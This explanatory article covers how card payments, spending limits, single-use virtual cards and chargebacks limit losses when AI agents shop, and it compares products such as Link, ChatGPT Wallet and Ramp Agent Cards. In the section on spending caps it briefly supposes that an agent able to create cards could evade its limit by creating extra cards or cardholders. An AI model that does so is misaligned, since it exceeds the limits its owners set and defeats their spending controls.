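# Spending limits, single-use virtual cards and chargebacks as safeguards for AI agent payments

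## How does a card payment work, and how can it be undone?

An agentic payment is one that an AI agent starts on behalf of a person or business. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For a purchase, the user describes a product and perhaps a budget, and the agent searches, picks a seller, fills in the checkout form and pays. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the companies that handle card payments offer several tools to limit the damage. A spending limit caps the amount that can be charged to a card, either per payment or over a period such as a month. A single-use virtual card is a card number that has no physical card and closes after one payment. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank takes a card payment back from the seller's side through the card network's dispute process. The card industry developed these tools with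 human shoppers, employees and card thieves in mind.

The more obvious safeguard is to have a person confirm each purchase before the agent can pay. This can catch many errors, but it returns to the user some of the work that the agent was supposed to take over. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the appeal of shopping agents as a single command in place of hours of research and dozens of clicks. Each confirmation screen reduces that convenience. Whether spending caps and reversals can replace per-purchase approval depends on what each does to a payment, and when.

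### Who takes part

A typical card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the seller, the issuer, the acquirer and the network. The issuer is the bank or company that provides the card and decides whether to accept each charge. The acquirer is the bank that receives card payments for the seller. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and acquirer, sets the rules and works out what each owes.

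Card networks deal mainly with financial institutions, not with cardholders or sellers. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, a tutorial for analysts at the US central bank, explains that Mastercard does not issue cards, lend to cardholders or contract directly with sellers. It prefers to have a regulated bank vouch for each seller, because a shop is more likely to fail than a bank. Visa's rules also govern the financial institutions that take part in its system, and Visa refers cardholders with questions about a charge to the issuer of their card. American Express is an exception, since it issues its own cards. A cardholder who regrets a purchase can therefore turn to the seller or the issuer, but cannot make a claim directly against the network.

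### An $80 purchase, step by step

Suppose a cardholder orders running shoes for $80 from an online shop. *How CAS Works*, by the US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, divides the processing of this payment into authorization, followed by clearing and settlement. Between authorization and clearing, the seller claims the money, a step called capture.

Authorization happens while the shopper waits at the checkout page. The shop passes the card details and the amount to its acquirer, which passes them to the network. According to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), the network identifies the issuer, validates the card's security features and forwards the request. According to Herbst-Murphy, the issuer's computers then check that the account is open, in good standing and able to cover the amount, and fraud controls run at several points along the route.

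The issuer also enforces spending limits at this point. Stripe, a payments company that serves sellers and also lets businesses issue cards, says in *Issuing authorizations* that its system checks the available balance, whether the card is active, and whether the card's spending controls allow the charge. A business that issues cards through Stripe can also have its own server make the final decision. If the server doesn't answer within two seconds, a default setting applies.

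If the issuer approves the payment, the approval goes back to the shop along the same route. The issuer puts a hold on $80 so the cardholder can't spend it elsewhere, but the shop doesn't receive any money yet. The hold lasts until it expires, someone cancels it or the shop captures the payment.

Capture normally follows authorization within 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, though hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. In its June 2024 guide for sellers, Visa advises online shops to ship the goods before they submit the charge. The captured amount can differ from the authorized one, which matters for spending limits because, on cards issued through Stripe, neither spending controls nor the card's status apply at capture. A capture that follows an approved authorization on these cards always succeeds. A user who freezes the card after noticing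 a strange purchase therefore stops new charges, but not a purchase the issuer has already authorized.

The shop typically sends its captured payments to the acquirer in a batch, at least once a day. Clearing is the exchange of information about these payments, in which the network sorts them by issuer and totals what each bank owes. In settlement, the money moves. The issuer pays, the acquirer credits the shop with $80 less fees, and the charge appears on the cardholder's statement. Under Mastercard's rules as Herbst-Murphy describes them, an issuer has to honor a transaction that the seller and acquirer submitted on time, so it cannot refuse to pay just because its customer has changed their mind. There are three separate procedures for undoing a payment.

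### Void, refund and chargeback

A void cancels the payment before the seller has collected the money. The issuer releases the hold, and the $80 becomes available again. The shopper can ask for a void by cancelling the order, but the seller's side has to send the cancellation. By default, an authorization for an online payment stays valid for about seven days on most networks, according to Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment*, and sellers can arrange up to 30 days on some. But a void is no longer possible once the seller captures the payment, which can happen the same day.

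Payment companies differ on how late a payment can be cancelled. According to Stripe's *What are void transactions*, a payment can be cancelled after capture as long as it has not settled, which in practice means before the day's batch goes out. An authorization that nobody captures eventually expires and the hold lapses, so a payment may also be undone without anyone cancelling it. But this is unreliable, because Stripe warns its card-issuing customers that a late capture can still arrive after the expiry.

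Once the payment has settled, the seller can return the money only as a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction and leaves the original charge on the record. Stripe tries to match each refund to its original purchase but calls the matching "an inexact science", and some refunds end up linked to the wrong purchase or to none. A refund still needs the seller's agreement. The card system sets no fixed deadline for it, because sellers set their own return policies, subject to consumer law. Visa lets sellers adopt policies such as no refunds, exchange only or store credit only, provided that the customer sees the policy before paying. On a website, that usually means a box to tick or a button to click near the end of the checkout, and when an agent does the shopping, it does this instead of the customer.

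A chargeback is the only one of the three that can go ahead against the seller's wishes. In a refund, the seller returns the customer's money directly, while in a chargeback the card issuer credits the customer, according to Stanford University's guidance for its departments that take cards. Only the issuer can start a chargeback. The cardholder complains to the issuer, which decides whether the complaint fits one of the network's dispute grounds, the listed reasons for a chargeback. Cardholders generally have up to 120 days to complain, and longer in some cases, according to Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*.

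On the Mastercard network, the $80 can then change hands several times:

1. The issuer files the chargeback and gives its reason. Mastercard credits the issuer with $80 and debits the acquirer.
2. The acquirer either accepts the loss or sends the charge back with evidence, for example proof of delivery. If it sends the charge back, Mastercard moves the $80 to the acquirer again.
3. The issuer can give up, or it can press the case, in some types of dispute through a preliminary round called pre-arbitration. An acquirer that ignores a pre-arbitration case for 30 days loses it.
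4. If neither side gives way, Mastercard rules on who bears the loss, and may add filing fees and penalties. The losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

The cardholder and the seller have no direct relationship in a chargeback, according to *Chargeback in the EU/EEA* (2020), a report by ECC-Net, the network of European consumer advice centers. Their banks argue the dispute using documents that the cardholder and seller supply. The loss still tends to fall on the seller. Visa explains that when a dispute is valid, the acquirer deducts the amount from the seller's account and covers the loss itself only if that account is empty.

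The European Consumer Centre Germany warns in *Chargeback* that money credited to the cardholder at the start of a dispute is provisional, and the bank may debit it again if it accepts the seller's arguments. The center says a dispute usually takes two to eight weeks, or longer if the seller objects.

In some countries, cardholders cannot insist on a chargeback. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service said in decision *DRN 5944347* that a chargeback is not a legal right, but that it expects a card provider to attempt one that has a reasonable prospect of success. Some countries give cardholders separate legal claims against the issuer, alongside the network's rules. Even so, chargebacks are not rare. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019.

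### Approving, capping and reversing

Approvals, limits and dispute rights do quite different things, though product descriptions often group them under a heading like "controls" or "protection". To see how they differ, suppose an agent makes an ordinary mistake and orders the $80 shoes in size 9 when the user asked for size 10.

Per-purchase approval happens before any money is committed. The user sees the shoes, the size and the price, and can say no. This works only if the screen shows the size and the user reads it, but of the three safeguards, only this one lets the user check the purchase itself against what they wanted.

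A spending limit of $100 would have allowed this $80 purchase. A limit of $50 would have blocked it, but would also have blocked the right pair of shoes. A limit gives the user a known maximum loss, which is very useful if the agent might otherwise order many pairs. But it can't reverse the $80 charge once it has gone through. Nor can a single-use card, though it can block a second charge.

Reversal is the last step, and it depends on the seller agreeing to a refund or the issuer finding a dispute ground that fits. ECC-Net describes a chargeback as a way to recover funds, "not a way to cancel the contract". The card network can return the money but can't retrieve the goods, so a user who wins the dispute may be left with both the $80 and the shoes. Visa tells sellers that they can lose both the payment and the merchandise. If the user did owe the money, the shop can still sue for it. The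 European Consumer Centre Germany says this rarely happens, though that is perhaps less reassuring for an $8,000 order than for an $80 one.

The case for dropping per-purchase approval is that the spending cap keeps the worst loss small and reversals recover part of the money misspent under it. Whether that is good enough depends on how many agent errors fall under the cap but won't be reversed by the seller or the issuer. Ordering the wrong shoe size may well be one of them, since the shop sent exactly what the order said.

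### Authorization and permission

The word "authorization" causes much of the confusion in this field. In the card system, it means that the issuer has approved a requested charge because the card, the account and the amount passed its tests. What the user allowed the agent to do is a separate matter, better called "permission".

The issuer authorized the purchase of the size 9 shoes even though the user had not permitted it. An agent may also find exactly the right shoes and have the charge declined because the card has reached its monthly limit. In an ordinary card payment, the issuer never learns what the user told the agent, so its authorization isn't evidence that the agent followed instructions. The word "approve" can be misread in the same way. Mastercard and Stripe both use it for the issuer's response, which a computer gives in a moment. A card product that promises real-time approval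 of every charge may only check charges automatically against a limit, with no person involved.

A user's permission is harder to pin down than a card authorization, which is a yes or a no with an amount and a time. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts an instruction to buy two tickets for a particular concert, at up to $400 each, with a standing instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday. The ticket purchase is easy to check against the instruction, but the grocery order leaves the agent some discretion, and the user and the agent's developer may disagree in good faith about whether that discretion covered a more expensive brand of coffee.

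Card industry documents use "authorization" to mean both the issuer's approval and the cardholder's consent. In Mastercard's list of chargeback categories, the "authorization-related" group includes cases where the seller failed to get required approval from the issuer. The same list puts "no cardholder authorization" under fraud, where the complaint is that the cardholder never agreed to the payment. An issuer can therefore approve a charge that the cardholder didn't agree to. Visa warns shops that an approved transaction can still be charged back if it turns out to be fraudulent.

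## Which products let AI agents pay, and who approves the purchase?

An issuer's authorization doesn't show what the user wanted, so companies that let agents pay need another way to get the user's permission. As of late 2026, users of the consumer wallets from Stripe and OpenAI approve every purchase. Some card products for businesses let a company set limits in advance, and its agents can then pay within those limits without asking each time. Visa and Mastercard supply card credentials that can work with either arrangement.

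### Instant Checkout, an early attempt

In late September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which let users buy products they found in the chat without going to the shop's website. At the launch, VentureBeat reported that users explicitly confirmed each step and that the payment credentials worked only for particular sellers and amounts.

OpenAI's checkout feature lasted about six months. Retailers disliked its 4% seller fee, few people used it, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. It also worked with only a small selection of sellers (Fortune, 2026). These problems mostly concern sellers, so the failure isn't good evidence that shoppers mind confirming each purchase.

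### How an agent token differs from a card number

If a user pastes a card number, expiry date and security code into a chat, the agent can try to pay any shop that takes the card, as often as the card's limits allow. To the issuer, each payment looks like an ordinary online purchase. The details still work after the agent finishes the task, and anyone who finds them in the chat or the agent's logs can try them too. The user has to cancel the card to be sure of preventing further payments.

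An agent token is a substitute card number that a card network ties to one agent. The network knows which real card stands behind it, so the charge still reaches the cardholder's account, but neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. Visa's version belongs to Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of services that AI companies can build into their agents. Visa describes a purchase roughly as follows:

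1. The user adds a card, proves their identity to the issuer and sets up a passkey, a login credential stored on a device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan.
2. The user tells the agent what to buy and confirms the instruction with the passkey.
3. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials for a specific amount at a specific seller. Visa checks this request against the user's instruction.
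4. The agent enters the credentials at the shop's checkout. When the shop's request for payment reaches Visa, Visa checks it against the credentials it gave out.

Such a token is much less useful to a thief than a card number, and Visa should be able to stop an agent that tries to pay a different shop or a higher price. But a payment request normally identifies the seller and the amount, not the shoe size, so the last check probably wouldn't catch the size 9 shoes. Visa says it also needs a way to match the seller identity the agent reports with the identifier the acquirer sends.

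### What the card networks offer

Visa Intelligent Commerce has no shopping app of its own. To use it, an AI company must complete Visa's certification and register its agent, so that Visa can verify the agent's digital signature whenever the agent requests credentials. The user's card can be credit, debit or prepaid, as long as it supports tokens.

In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that agents in OpenAI's products would be able to pay at the more than 175 million places that accept Visa. Users would set spending caps, restrict which sellers the agent could pay, and choose approval thresholds, presumably amounts below which the agent could buy without asking. The Next Web noted that the announcement gave no launch date, price or user interface. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the companies didn't yet know what the product would look like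 for users. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might eventually buy computing services by itself within limits set by the user. Fortune reported that Visa expected most shopping purchases to need the consumer's approval at first.

Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay, which uses agent tokens called Agentic Tokens. In *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, Mastercard executives Fourez and Haymond (2025) say that an agent makes every payment, including recurring ones, within permissions and limits that the user sets. Mastercard ties each payment to a specific interaction with the agent, so the user can see which agent paid and where the goods came from. Citi and US Bank cardholders could use Agent Pay first, and Mastercard planned to include all its US cardholders by mid-November 2025. Fourez and Haymond don't describe a mandatory approval for each purchase, which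 would make little sense for recurring payments.

Visa offers data that should make purchases easier to track and disputes easier to manage. Mastercard offers "dispute support" without giving details. Neither offer includes a promise to refund a user whose agent bought the wrong thing, and in June The Next Web listed who bears that loss as an unresolved question. Mastercard is also working with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, to standardize a record of the amount, seller and product that a shopper agreed to. This is close to a signed mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what the user told the agent to buy and on what terms.

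### Link's wallet for agents

Link is Stripe's digital wallet, where shoppers store their cards and bank accounts. Stripe has added a version for AI agents, which Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* introduced as a way for them to spend without seeing the user's real payment details. *Data* (Konrad, 2026) reported in October that about 200 agents, including Meta's Muse, Grok Bot and Instinct, used Link, up from about 70 in September. Stripe's lead in AI shopping has made the card networks nervous, according to Yang's *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*.

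When the agent is ready to pay, it sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase. The user has 30 minutes to approve it, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers. Link provides a credential only after the user approves. The credential is usually a single-use virtual card, though some sellers can accept a Stripe token instead. If shipping or tax raises the price, the agent must request approval for the new total.

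A single-use virtual card number still works while the agent holds it. Stripe tells developers to save the number straight to a file, because otherwise it can end up in the model's context and in logs. The damage from a leak is limited, since the card can't be used twice and the user has approved only a certain amount.

That amount is also the main limit the user controls. Link sets its own caps per purchase, per day and per 30 days. It tells users that their limit may depend on their purchase behavior and which agent they use, and that they can't have it increased.

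At launch, Hill wrote that a person had to review each request, and that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. It isn't entirely clear whether a person still has to review each request. According to Link's FAQ, users must still approve every purchase with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint. Link doesn't accept passwords for this, to ensure that only a human can approve. But Link's product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, offers the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest".

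The FAQ seems more reliable, because Stripe's developer instructions treat each spend request as a single purchase that the customer must approve, and Link lists a charge made without biometric approval among the grounds for a refund. The budget option may be a feature that Stripe hasn't fully introduced, or a loose way of saying that the user approves a maximum amount. Until Stripe clears this up, users shouldn't assume they can approve a budget once and leave the agent to shop.

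Approving every purchase does not guarantee that the user gets the product they approved. Link describes the approval as "only an approval of the proposed spend amount" and holds the user responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed. The agent supplies the description that the user reads and does not have to list the items. Suppose the user approves a request for "running shoes, size 10, $80", but the agent has put size 9 in the basket. The amount is right, so the payment goes through. This kind of approval screen lets the user catch a bad choice that the agent reports accurately, but not a mistake about what the agent is ordering.

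Link's refund policy doesn't cover the same mistake either. Link says it may refund up to $500 per transaction if the user asks within 120 days. This can apply if the user was charged twice, believes the charge was unauthorized or had already disconnected the agent. Link won't review requests from users whose complaint is that the agent chose a different product, seller or option than they intended. It sends those users to the agent's developer and suggests returning the goods to the seller. Users can still file a dispute with their bank. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on October 20, the agent's transactions are legally binding on the user.

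### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works through dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, and is open only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible US card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also mentions agents in Codex and ChatGPT Work, but the company is starting with dots.

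The user first stores a card in OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card to be charged, and approves the order with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The card network issues a token only after this approval, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026). The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so a shop can accept it through its existing checkout. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

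OpenAI calls its wallet the first that both hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Link's older wallet now does both, so the claim is hard to accept as it stands. However, OpenAI asks users to review the items as well as the total, which gives them a chance to stop an order for the wrong size, while Link describes its approval as covering only the amount.

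Cardholders keep their existing protections for what OpenAI calls eligible disputes. Constantin gives the example of a defective item, which is the seller's responsibility, so the example doesn't cover cases where the agent chose the wrong product. American Express has a separate protection for agent errors.

A purchase can still fail after the user approves it. Shops and payment companies have spent years building systems to stop automated checkouts, and their fraud filters may decline an agent's legitimate payment (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Some companies also restrict agents deliberately. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, and United Airlines announced restrictions on agents the week ChatGPT Wallet launched (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

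### Cards for business agents

Businesses can already give an agent a card and let it spend without asking for approval. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, offers Agent Cards in early access. According to Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents*, each card uses a Visa Intelligent Commerce token and works for one agent and one transaction. The business can cap the amount, set an expiry date and add a merchant lock, which restricts the card to one seller or one category of seller. The card then operates "without a human in the loop", and the system declines any charge that breaks the rules. The business can still require approval above a certain amount.

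Limiting a card to a single transaction limits overspending, but it doesn't prevent every mistake, despite Ramp's claim that it "eliminates any risk of error or overspending". Even with a spending cap and a merchant lock, an agent could still buy shoes in the wrong size. Ramp says that if the shop agrees to a refund, the money returns to the original funding source even if the single-use card has closed. It makes no promise about disputes over an agent's mistake.

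Stripe sells the tools behind Link's wallet to businesses as Issuing for agents. Hill says that a business can design its own cards, decide when and how agents move money, and use spending controls to limit them. A business can therefore leave out the approval step that Link requires of consumers.

| Product | What the agent holds | Limits the user can set | Approval of each purchase | Promise about disputes |
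|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Agent token, with credentials for a specific amount and seller | Payment instructions; caps and seller restrictions planned for ChatGPT | Depends on the product; the user confirms instructions with a passkey | Data to help manage disputes |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Agent token | Permissions and limits, including for recurring payments | No general requirement stated | "Dispute support", without details |
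| Link wallet for agents | Single-use virtual card or Stripe token | Amount of each purchase; Link sets the overall caps | Required, with a biometric check or passkey | Possible refund of up to $500, but not for the agent's wrong choice |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Network token, issued after approval | No standing limits at launch | Required, with a security check | The card's existing protections for eligible disputes |
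| Ramp Agent Cards | Visa token for one agent and one transaction | Amount, seller and expiry | Not required; the business can add it | None stated for agent errors |
| Stripe Issuing for agents | Card issued by the business, such as a single-use virtual card | Spending controls chosen by the business | The business decides | None stated |

### Have caps replaced approval?

Most consumer products still require a person to approve an agent's purchases. Link and ChatGPT Wallet both do, and they apply spending caps as well. The wider market looks similar. In September, Visa's product chief wrote in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch* (Forestell, 2026) that the "vast majority" of deployments had kept a human in the loop, although pilots with more autonomy were growing quickly. Visa would like agents to buy more freely, so it has little reason to exaggerate how often people still approve purchases.

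Forestell attributes the delay to a lack of trust. In a Harris Poll survey for Visa in May 2026, only 23% of US consumers said they trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The figure rose to 61% when they were asked about transactions secured by Visa. The second figure is partly an advertisement for Visa, and survey answers don't reliably predict what people will do once the product is on their phone. Still, the first figure helps explain why companies launched with approval screens.

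Spending caps have gone further in replacing approval in business purchasing, at least in what products allow. Forestell expects businesses to adopt agentic payments sooner because they tend to deal with known suppliers under existing commercial rules. Fortune cites Mastercard's example of a coffee shop that lets an agent buy advertising services for a launch campaign. Ramp's cards can run without approval, but they are still in early access, and having that option doesn't show how many companies use it. Ramp's own page quotes a customer who likes its purchasing software because "nothing goes through without somebody looking at it".

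The companies expect consumers to leave more of the decision to agents. OpenAI says users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance by setting "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods", according to Steele. It plans to keep biometric checks and records of what the user permitted, but the checks would then apply to the general rules instead of each basket. Stripe announced a similar plan when it launched Link's wallet for agents.

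Forestell, quoted by The Next Web, has described how the change might come about: after a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" Those approvals would be a fairly good reason to say yes if the user had read each screen and found nothing wrong, but a much weaker one if the user had stopped reading after the first twenty.

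## How do spending limits and single-use cards cap a loss?

When nobody checks an agent's purchases, the limits on its card largely determine how much it can lose. Stripe's card-issuing service is a useful example because Stripe documents how each control works and where it can fail. Businesses can use the service to create cards for their own agents or, if they run a platform, for their customers' agents.

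Suppose a running club wants an agent to buy shoes for its members, usually at about $80 an order. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes giving each agent its own virtual card. The club's software sets the card's rules when it asks Stripe to create the card, and the club can change them later. In Stripe's example, the card allows at most $100 per charge and $1,000 per month.

A card gets a default limit of $500 a day only if the club sets no spending limit of its own, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. A club that sets only a $100 limit per charge therefore appears to lose the daily cap, and the agent could make any number of $100 purchases. Stripe also caps each authorization at $10,000 by default.

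### What happens when the agent tries to pay

When the agent enters the card details at a shop's checkout, the request goes through two sets of checks:

1. Stripe checks that the card is active, that the club's balance covers the amount and that the purchase fits the card's rules. If it doesn't, Stripe declines it without consulting the club.
2. If the purchase passes, Stripe sends an approval request to the club's server. The request contains the amount, the seller's name, category and location, and any notes that the club attached to the card, such as an order number.
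3. The server approves or declines. Stripe suggests comparing the seller with the agent's task and the amount with the expected price, and looking for an unusual number of recent attempts. Stripe also provides a fraud score.
4. If the server doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe applies a fallback setting.

The second set of checks is optional. If the club has no such server, Stripe approves any purchase that passes its own checks.

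Two seconds is too short for a person to read and consider the request. Increase, another card provider, allows four seconds, according to its *Real-time decisions* documentation, which isn't much better. The server can decline a doubtful purchase and alert a person, who can then have the agent try again.

The fallback setting matters most when the club's server is down. If it is set to approve, the club loses its own checks, though Stripe still applies the card's limits. If it is set to decline, the agent can't buy anything until the server recovers. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* also describes a feature called Autopilot, which approves or declines purchases using rules the business sets in advance.

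More rarely, the card network may also approve a purchase that Stripe declined. This can happen when a business has its own range of card numbers and lets the network decide if Stripe doesn't respond in time. Stripe tells these businesses to treat the purchase as approved, because the seller may still collect the money.

### Limiting the card to certain sellers

A merchant category code is a four-digit number that identifies a merchant's line of business, such as 5812 for restaurants. Stripe lets a business choose which merchant categories a card works in. In its example, an agent that books travel gets a card that works at airlines and hotels but not at restaurants or shops.

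A spending limit for one category doesn't block purchases in others. Stripe gives the example of a $40 weekly limit on fast food. The agent can't spend more than $40 a week on burgers, but it can still buy a television with the card unless the business also restricts which categories it can buy from.

Category codes are also quite coarse. A card restricted to airlines works at every airline, for any route and date. According to Airwallex's *Merchant Brand Controls*, the category depends on the transaction, not the company, so one company's sales can presumably fall into several categories. Airwallex, which also issues cards to businesses, therefore lets a business restrict a card by brand, for example by allowing Uber without allowing all transport companies.

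Locking a card to a particular seller restricts it further. Checkout.com's *Card controls* (2025) describes a lock that uses the seller's identification number, and Marqeta can restrict a card to one seller or a group of sellers. As of May 2026, Stripe offered this kind of lock only in a private preview.

Stripe's other customers can build something similar with their own server. In the sample request in *Issuing for agents*, the business has attached a note that the card is for "supplier_acme", so the server can decline charges from anyone else. But the charge in the sample comes from "Acme Supplies", so the business needs software that recognizes the two names as the same company. Even a perfect merchant lock does little to limit purchases at a large online marketplace, where the agent can buy almost anything from the permitted seller.

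### The most an agent can spend

If a card closes after *k* payments of at most *a* dollars each, the agent can spend at most *k* × *a* dollars on it. The total is harder to control when a limit renews or the agent has several cards.

| Cards | Calculation | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| One single-use card, $100 per charge | 1 × $100 | $100 |
| One card that closes after five payments, $100 per charge | 5 × $100 | $500 |
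| One card with limits of $100 per charge and $1,000 per month | 12 × $1,000 over a year | $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year |
| Ten of these monthly cards with no shared limit | 10 × $1,000 | $10,000 a month |
| Ten of these monthly cards with a shared limit of $3,000 per month | The shared limit applies | $3,000 a month |

A single-use card still needs a limit on the amount. The sample instruction in Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* creates a card that closes after one payment but sets no spending limit. The $500 default would presumably apply, so the agent could spend up to $500 on an order that should have cost $80.

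A monthly limit suits repeated purchases, but the possible loss grows for as long as the card stays open. *Issuing for agents* calls the limit's period "rolling", while *Issuing spending controls* says that date-based periods start at midnight UTC. If the limit does reset at midnight on the first of the month, an agent could spend $1,000 shortly before midnight and another $1,000 shortly after. To end a subscription, the club has to cancel the card rather than wait for it to expire, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards.

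Stripe's shared limit covers all the cards of one cardholder, the person or business in whose name the club registers them. If the club registers each agent as a separate cardholder, the agents don't share a limit.

Some of Stripe's customers can also ask an AI agent to create cards and cardholders. Such an agent could presumably get around a card's limit by creating another card, and a cardholder's limit by creating another cardholder. The club would do better not to let any agent that shops create cards or cardholders.

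The balance that funds the cards also limits what all the agents can spend together. Stripe checks it before approving a purchase and then holds the amount until the seller collects it, so a club can limit its losses between top-ups by keeping only $2,000 there. This doesn't help if the club tops up the balance automatically.

### Why a charge can exceed the limit

Stripe checks a card's limit only at authorization, so the seller may later collect more than the limit allows. In an example from Stripe, the issuer authorizes $75 and the seller then collects $92, perhaps because the seller added a tip or charged the wrong amount. An $80 limit per charge would not have stopped the $92 payment.

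The card networks limit how much a seller can add to the authorized amount. Visa (2024) lets most online sellers add up to 15%, restaurants, taxis and beauty salons up to 20%, and car rental companies 15% or $75, whichever is greater. Mastercard has a similar 20% allowance for tips on online restaurant orders in the US, according to Toast's *MasterCard*, a support page for restaurants.

Under Visa's rules, an online shop with a $75 authorization could collect up to $86.25, and a restaurant up to $90. The $92 charge, almost 23% above the authorized amount, exceeds both limits. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023) lists charges above the authorized amount under the dispute ground "No Authorization". In Stripe's example, the extra $17 is disputed on a similar ground, and Stripe's customers have 110 days after the transaction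 clears to submit such a dispute. But if the shop had collected $86.25, the charge would have been within Visa's limit, and the club would probably have to ask the shop to return the extra $11.25.

Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* gives the same percentages and says that Airwallex has to honor charges within them. It warns that such a charge can exceed the card's limit and even push a business's balance below zero. A club that wants to lose no more than $100 on an online purchase should therefore set the limit at about $86.95, which leaves room for another 15%. Payments within the European Economic Area don't need this precaution, because Visa requires the two amounts to match there.

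The margin doesn't protect against a force post, a charge that a seller captures without authorization. Network rules require the issuer to process force posts, even on a closed card. In one of Stripe's examples, a $15 purchase closes a single-use card, and a $5 force post then goes through. The business has paid $20 and may have to dispute the second charge. According to *Issuing*, a Stripe support page on payment errors, Stripe offers refunds for errors it caused but sends customers back to the seller if the seller overcharged them.

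These exceptions also weaken formal guarantees about an agent's budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) works through a proof that an agent stays within its budget when it pays with tools such as single-use virtual cards. The proof assumes that the total charged to each card, including fees and retries, can never exceed the card's limit. On Stripe's cards, a late tip or a force post can break that assumption. The proof could still hold if the budget left enough room for the extra charges, but it's hard to say how much room a force post needs.

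### Late totals, simultaneous purchases and old limits

Stripe enforces a monthly limit by adding up the agent's spending on a "best-effort basis", and it warns that a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total. A person shopping by hand would rarely notice the delay, but software can place many orders in that time and could exceed the limit.

Suppose the agent has spent $900 of its $1,000 monthly limit, so it has room for one more $100 purchase. A fault then makes it place a $100 order every second. If each order takes the full 30 seconds to count toward the total, Stripe checks 30 orders against the same $900 and approves them all. The agent has now spent $3,900, which is $2,900 over the limit.

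The overshoot is roughly the number of orders per second, multiplied by the limit per charge and the delay in seconds, so a lower limit per charge reduces it. With only the monthly limit, a faulty agent could spend $30,000 at the start of the month by placing 30 orders of $1,000 each.

An actual loss would probably be smaller than these worst-case figures. Thirty seconds is the longest delay Stripe mentions, and an agent that fills in checkout forms usually takes more than a second per order. The club's balance might also run out, or a fraud filter might stop the orders. The risk is greater when several agents share a card or pay through a direct software connection.

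The same problem can occur in a budget that the agents' own software keeps. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), who work for the payment-controls vendor ChainIT, point out in *Provable Authority* that two simultaneous requests can defeat a limit if both read the same balance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) gives the example of two agents that each see one unit left in a budget and each spend it. The record can then show a balance of zero, which looks correct even though the agents have spent two units.

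The usual solution is to reserve the money before paying. The software checks the budget and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. If $100 remains and one agent reserves it, the next agent finds nothing left. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that this keeps a task within its budget, however many agents work on it and however often they retry, as long as the money spent plus the money reserved never exceeds the budget. But the proof covers one task at a time. Ten tasks with budgets of $500 each could still cost $5,000 in total unless the account also has an overall budget.

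Reserved money can't be used for other purchases in the meantime. Dividing a $1,000 budget equally among ten agents also prevents double spending, but an agent that needs $150 can't pay, even though the other nine may have $900 unused. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* instead describes a method that lets agents transfer unused money to each other.

It's also hard to know when to release a reservation. If a payment gets no response, it may have failed, or it may have succeeded and the confirmation may be late. Waiting longer can't settle the question for certain, and if the software releases the money too early, another agent may spend it again. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that keeps money reserved if an agent may already have spent it. If an agent claims $300 of a $500 trip budget and the system then withdraws its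 allowance, the $300 stays reserved and only $200 remains for the rest of the trip.

The running club could build reservations into the server that answers Stripe's approval requests. The server would keep its own total, so it could decline the second of the 30 orders without waiting for Stripe's total to update. The club would have to set the fallback to decline orders when the server doesn't respond. Otherwise, a flood of orders could overload the server and bypass the check.

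An agent can also rely on an outdated limit. If it checked a $20,000 purchasing limit only at the start of its work, and the organization then cut the limit to $10,000, the agent would still treat a $15,000 order as permitted.

Card limits handle this mistake well because the issuer checks each purchase against its own current limit, whatever figure the agent remembers. This works only if someone has also changed the limit on the card. Lowering the limit, like freezing the card, doesn't stop a purchase that the issuer has already authorized.

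### Tight limits and failed purchases

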